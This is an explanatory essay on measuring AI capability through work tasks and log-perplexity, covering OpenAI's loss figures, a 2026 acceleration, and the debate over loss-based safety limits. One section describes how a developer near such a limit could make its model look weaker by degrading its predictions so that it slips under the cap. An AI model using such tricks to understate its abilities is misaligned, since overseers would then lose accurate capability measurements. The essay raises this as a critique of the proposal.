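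Hong and colleagues also removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping solved tasks keeps the test useful for comparing new models, but the average then doesn't show how much of Epoch AI's work a model can do, because it leaves out every task that AI has taken over.

### Intelligence or usefulness?

Success at work is arguably the best available evidence of intelligence. A job counts as an environment under Legg and Hutter's definition, and it is a demanding one because it combines memory, planning, perception and dealing with surprises. A job is also harder to train for than a published exam. The Epoch AI test revealed a difference between two models that dozens of benchmarks had missed. When GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery, it failed to understand what it was doing, and that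 failure should count as a lack of intelligence under any useful definition.

One argument for calling it usefulness is that the result depends on more than intelligence. A brilliant new employee might do badly in the first week because nobody has explained what the boss wants. A model can fail for the same reason, or because it can't open a file or lacks permission to send an email. Fixing these problems makes the model more useful but no smarter. Halving its running costs also makes it worth using for more jobs without improving its abilities. Spreadsheets have been extremely useful to accountants without being intelligent at all.

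Whether a failure at work counts against a system's intelligence therefore depends on its cause. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style for the graphic design task, and the model still produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, so missing context can't explain much of that failure. Giving the same examples to a capable designer who had never worked at Epoch AI would be even more informative. If the designer also produced a cluttered chart, the examples would be at fault. If not, the model would lack an ability the designer has.

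Epoch AI's test includes a similar comparison. No model met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. The employee standard is relevant to deciding whether to hand over the work, but the contractor standard is better for judging ability because a contractor, like a model, has to start from the instructions and whatever files come with them.

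## Intelligence as accuracy of prediction

Checking predictions of text is much easier than grading professional work, which takes an expert, or timing long tasks, which takes days of somebody's work. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts what comes next in a vast number of documents. At each point it gives a probability to every possible token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers can compare these probabilities with what the author wrote.

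In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that AI companies should use a score of this kind to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, the score measures prediction but not steering.

### Why logarithmic scoring rewards honesty

Logarithmic scoring gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty is 0 for a forecast of 100%, 0.69 for 50%, 4.61 for 1% and infinite for 0%.

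Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. The table shows the average penalty they should expect for reporting different probabilities. The last column uses a simpler rule, a penalty of 1 − *p*.

| Reported chance of rain | Logarithmic penalty | Penalty of 1 − *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.30 |

The simpler rule rewards exaggeration, since the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. Under the logarithmic rule, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their actual belief, whatever that belief is and however many outcomes there are. Any other report raises the expected penalty by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the report.

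The logarithmic penalty for a sentence is also the sum of the penalties for its tokens. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum.

The same sum gives the size of a compressed file, since the best code uses −log₂ *p* bits for an event of probability *p*. If a sender and a receiver run the same language model, the sender can transmit a document in about as many bits as the model's total penalty, calculated with base-2 logarithms. Better prediction therefore gives better compression, and a good compressor can also be used to predict. Pachocki relies on this equivalence. He thinks most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data.

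### Log-perplexity on a three-token sentence

Log-perplexity is the average penalty per token. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to token *xᵢ* after seeing all the earlier ones. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or pretraining loss, and lower is better. Perplexity itself is *e* to the power of *L*.

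The sentence "Birds can fly" has three tokens if each word is one token. A model might give "Birds" a probability of 1% as an opening word, "can" 20% after "Birds", and "fly" 50% after "Birds can". The penalties are 4.61, 1.61 and 0.69, so the log-perplexity is 6.91 divided by 3, or 2.30. The perplexity is 10, which means the average penalty is the same as if each token had been one of ten equally likely options. The sentence would take about 10 bits if compressed with this model.

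The calculation doesn't show whether the model can use its predictions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that log-perplexity doesn't measure success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well it still correlates with perceived real-world performance.

Two models' scores are comparable only if the models predict the same text and split it into the same tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 200. One splits the passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, while the other splits it into 200 longer tokens and scores 1.00. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* points out that a developer can lower a model's perplexity just by changing the size of its vocabulary. The usual remedy is to adjust for how each model splits text, for instance by dividing the total penalty by the number of characters.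 Taylor and McCoy propose such a correction in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. Using it, they found that Meta's Llama Scout predicted text substantially worse than models that use far fewer parameters at a time.

### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, the models as they were after pretraining. OpenAI measured it on part of its internal source code that it had kept out of the training data. Internal code has a clear advantage over public text, which can easily end up in training data by accident.

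KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a value of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. That corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, meaning the model typically assigned the right token a probability of 37%. Pachocki links this level to fluent conversation. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that later improvements accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

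The improvements were uneven. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 Astra it had fallen by a large amount. A model that OpenAI hasn't released scored better still.

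Linking abilities to values on the scale is much easier afterward than in advance. Yudkowsky observed in response to the graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. A company that expects its next model to score 0.05 lower therefore can't tell from the number alone what the model will be able to do. This is a serious problem for setting a safety limit, but a much smaller one for tracking whether pretraining has improved.

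Equal drops in the score also may not be equally important. Some of any text is impossible to predict, such as an arbitrary name that a programmer picked for a variable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero. Nobody knows where that floor is for OpenAI's code. Suppose log-perplexity falls from 0.99 to 0.80 across a series of models. That is 39% of the possible reduction if the floor is 0.50, but 66% if it is 0.70.

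### A sharp break in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's data for METR by fitting a line with one bend to the scores of the released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability the models gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year before the bend and 17% a year after it.

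The factor of seven is uncertain. METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on the method used to fit the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The data set has only 13 models, few of them from after the bend.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of test code is small. OpenAI also changed the way its models split text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether it corrected the figures for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which raises the penalty per token. Without a correction, the change could have hidden some progress around 2024, but it wouldn't explain a sudden drop in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

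Code could also be a misleading choice of text. If OpenAI put more code into the training data of its recent models, their predictions of code would improve faster than their predictions of text in general. A test on ordinary prose would settle this for OpenAI's models. For open-weight models, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared scores on code, web text and a mixture of other data, and found that the three correlated strongly. The choice of text therefore probably matters less than this objection suggests.

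gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the measurements but offers a different, unmysterious explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply those two years of ideas and use computing power it already had. The largest training runs take perhaps three or four months, which leaves enough time for another big improvement between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. gw thinks any other explanation has to do better than this one.

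If OpenAI was catching up, the loss curve of a company that hadn't stalled should bend less or not at all. Anthropic's loss curve, published in early December, offers a partial test. Techkoll reports that, by METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's account fairly well, although it leaves room for some real acceleration at both companies. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help to distinguish bigger training runs from better methods.

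The distinction matters for forecasts, because a company can catch up only once. Pachocki expects that AI could help produce a similar burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If that happens, the fast rate could continue after OpenAI has used up its backlog.

Techkoll reports that two broader measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index, show no bend in early 2026. In a research note, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest that capability depends both on how well a base model predicts and on how well the final model uses many output tokens, for example by reasoning at length. OpenAI may have made most of its progress in using tokens while its loss was flat, and more of it in prediction in 2026. Both indices let models use as many tokens as they need, so they would reflect either kind of progress.

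### Equal loss, unequal ability

Two models with similar prediction scores can differ widely in capability. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, apparently on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By the index's formula, a model at 127 should score about 2% on ARC-AGI-1, and one at 149 about 68%. Much of the difference in capability came from reinforcement learning.

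In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and replied to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main point, however, is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. According to Techkoll's summary of his evidence, large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in capability at Anthropic too, including on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with almost no change in loss.

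A small change in loss can also accompany a large change in ability because loss is averaged over tokens. Suppose a solution to a problem is 1,000 tokens long, and whether it is correct depends on only one of them. If a model's probability for that token rises from 1% to 90%, its success rate rises from about 1% to about 90%. Its log-perplexity on the solution falls by only 0.0045, because its probabilities for the other 999 tokens haven't changed.

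Ivanov estimated how fast capability grows when loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores. When two models' base models have the same log-perplexity, the one released a year later scores 6.9 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0.

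The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Progress at fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast as progress overall, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress if the result carries over to the leading companies' models, but he isn't sure that it does.

Under a shared cap, progress at fixed loss could be slower or faster than Ivanov's rate. Developers of open-weight models often train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so some of their progress may depend on advances elsewhere that the cap would slow. But Ivanov's sample includes only reasoning models, so it leaves out jumps like the one from GPT-4o to o3, when OpenAI gained 22 points in about a year, three times his rate. Companies under a cap would also have good reason to look for another jump of this kind.

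### Using loss as a limit

Pachocki proposes that each company adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a certain milestone. The main alternative is to limit the computing power used in training. In the reactions collected by Don't Worry About the Vase, a METR employee argues that loss is much better for this purpose because companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on loss would cover those gains.

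Kaplan objects that a limit would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that reinforcement learning has its own alignment challenges, so shifting toward it would be counterproductive for safety. He also reports Anthropic's point that companies could spend the waiting period finding better ways to train, then advance faster once the limit rose.

The number is also easy to game. Companies usually want good scores, but a company near a limit would want its model to look worse, and it could easily make the model's predictions worse. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

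Less obviously, a company could halve the probability of every sensible token and spread the other half thinly over thousands of nonsense symbols. The model would still rank the sensible tokens in the same order, and the company could remove this step at any time. Log-perplexity would rise by ln 2, or 0.69. OpenAI's trend line has fallen by only about 0.2 since 2022, so this would more than cancel four years of progress. An auditor with access to the model would easily find this, but would find it harder to catch a company that had trained its model to predict badly on certain kinds of text.

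Even without cheating, log-perplexity can favor the less accurate of two models, as Petar Veličković and colleagues proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026). If a model becomes more confident without becoming sufficiently more accurate, its score gets worse. Suppose model A picks the right one of two options 90% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 99.9%. Model B is right 80% of the time and gives its choice a probability of 80%. A's average penalty is 0.69, about the same as for giving each option 50%, while B's is 0.50. If A gave its choice a probability of 90%, matching its accuracy, its penalty would drop to 0.33 and it would score better than B.

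Whether B should rank higher than A depends on the use. A doctor who relies on the stated probabilities should prefer B, because A's probabilities imply an error rate of one in a thousand when the actual rate is one in ten. A is the better choice for someone who needs only the answers.

Veličković and colleagues also proved that if a transformer, the usual kind of language model, predicts one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another that it gets wrong despite very low perplexity. Roughly, changing one token in a very long text barely affects the model's predictions, so it can confidently continue as if nothing had changed. One confident mistake then has almost no effect on an average over thousands of correct tokens. Low perplexity on a text therefore doesn't guarantee that the model got the important part right.

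### How well do people predict text?

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the American mathematician Claude Shannon tested how well people could predict English text. A person guessed a passage one character at a time, choosing from 26 letters and a space, and kept guessing each character until they got it right. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was correct 79 times and the second guess was correct another eight times.

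Shannon saw that these guesses could be used to compress the text. He imagined that the guesser had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. The twin could reconstruct the passage from only the number of guesses each character took. Most of these numbers are ones, so they compress well. From tests in which people saw up to 100 characters of context, Shannon estimated that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

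Guesses don't reveal exact probabilities, so Shannon could give only a range. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King instead asked 12 people to bet on the next character. A gambler's money grows fastest in the long run when the bets match the gambler's honest probabilities, so the growth rate works as a logarithmic score. Their estimate was about 1.34 bits per character.

Shannon's figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because he used a biography of Thomas Jefferson and OpenAI used source code, which is full of repetition and fixed patterns. At roughly four characters per token, his range converts to a log-perplexity of 1.7 to 3.6, while even GPT-3.5 scored 0.99. A fair comparison would need a human baseline on the same text.

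*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) compared people with language models at guessing the next token in passages from the web. Sixty people made about 18,500 guesses and were right about 29% of the time. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 49% of the time on the same passages, and a model with only 125 million parameters did better than nearly all the people. Because nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people judged which of two tokens was more likely, and used the answers to estimate a human perplexity. People again did worse than even small language models.

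GPT-3 was therefore superhuman at the task it trained on, but not at much else. In OpenAI's own tests in 2020, it got only 29% of two-digit multiplication problems right. Predicting web text depends heavily on knowledge that has little to do with solving problems, such as which phrases are common on shopping sites and how people punctuate lists. GPT-3 had trained on about 300 billion tokens, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. The people in the experiment also had little practice at guessing tokens. Readers normally try to follow what a text means, and someone can understand an argument perfectly without knowing whether its author will write "however" or "but".

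Perfectly predicting what people write is also far beyond human ability. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its prime factors. The author could easily produce the page by multiplying primes and writing each product before its factors, but a reader could predict the factors only by factoring the product. So a model that predicts text better than people do on average may still have much to learn from text, and may not match people at other tasks.

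A model can also be measured against people by how long its writing could pass for theirs. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains an approach by Barnett and Besiroglu in which a model with lower log-perplexity lasts longer in a Turing test. Suppose an ideal judge knows exactly how likely people and the model each are to produce any given text. If the model's log-perplexity on human writing is 0.01 above the lowest possible value, each token of human text gives the judge an average of 0.01 nats of evidence that a person wrote it. Odds of 100 to 1 require ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, so the judge needs about 460 tokens, or twice as many if the excess log-perplexity is halved.

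Liu calculated that scaling up GPT models until they produced human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP. Less than three years later, models were helping to prove famous theorems. The estimate was a poor guide partly because a proof doesn't have to read as though a person wrote it. A judge could probably tell almost immediately that a machine wrote the 17 million lines of Lean behind the Riemann proof, but the proof would still be correct.

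### Predicting sequences that no person wrote

*SuperARC* (2025), by Hector Zenil and colleagues, tests systems on sequences of digits that simple computer programs generate, rather than on human text. A system has to continue a sequence or find a program that produces it. A program that only stores the sequence and prints it earns little credit, because it doesn't compress the sequence.

The idea is to separate finding a rule from noticing which symbols tend to follow which. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 continues with 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, because each block is followed by a copy with the zeros and ones swapped. A very short program can generate the sequence forever, but zeros and ones are equally common in it, so counting digits does not uncover the rule. Zenil and colleagues criticize compression programs such as GZIP for the same reason, because they look for repeated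 pieces, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program of any kind that generates the sequence.

They found that newer language models were not reliably better at the test than older ones, and attributed any progress mostly to memorization and more training data. Their own hybrid method beat the language models on short binary sequences. It draws on the outputs of a huge number of small programs that they had run in advance, so its success on sequences from small programs isn't surprising. The comparison also predates the models of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, make it hard to accept the researchers' suspicion that language models are fundamentally limited to appearing to master language.

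Generated sequences remove one unfair advantage, since knowing how people write doesn't help predict them. But like Legg and Veness's random programs, they may produce patterns that suit algorithms better than people. Zenil and colleagues present their framework as suitable for people and animals too, but they compared only programs. A person with a pencil might quickly spot the swapped blocks but miss a rule of the same length involving, say, remainders after division by seven, so program length is a poor guide to which one a person will find.
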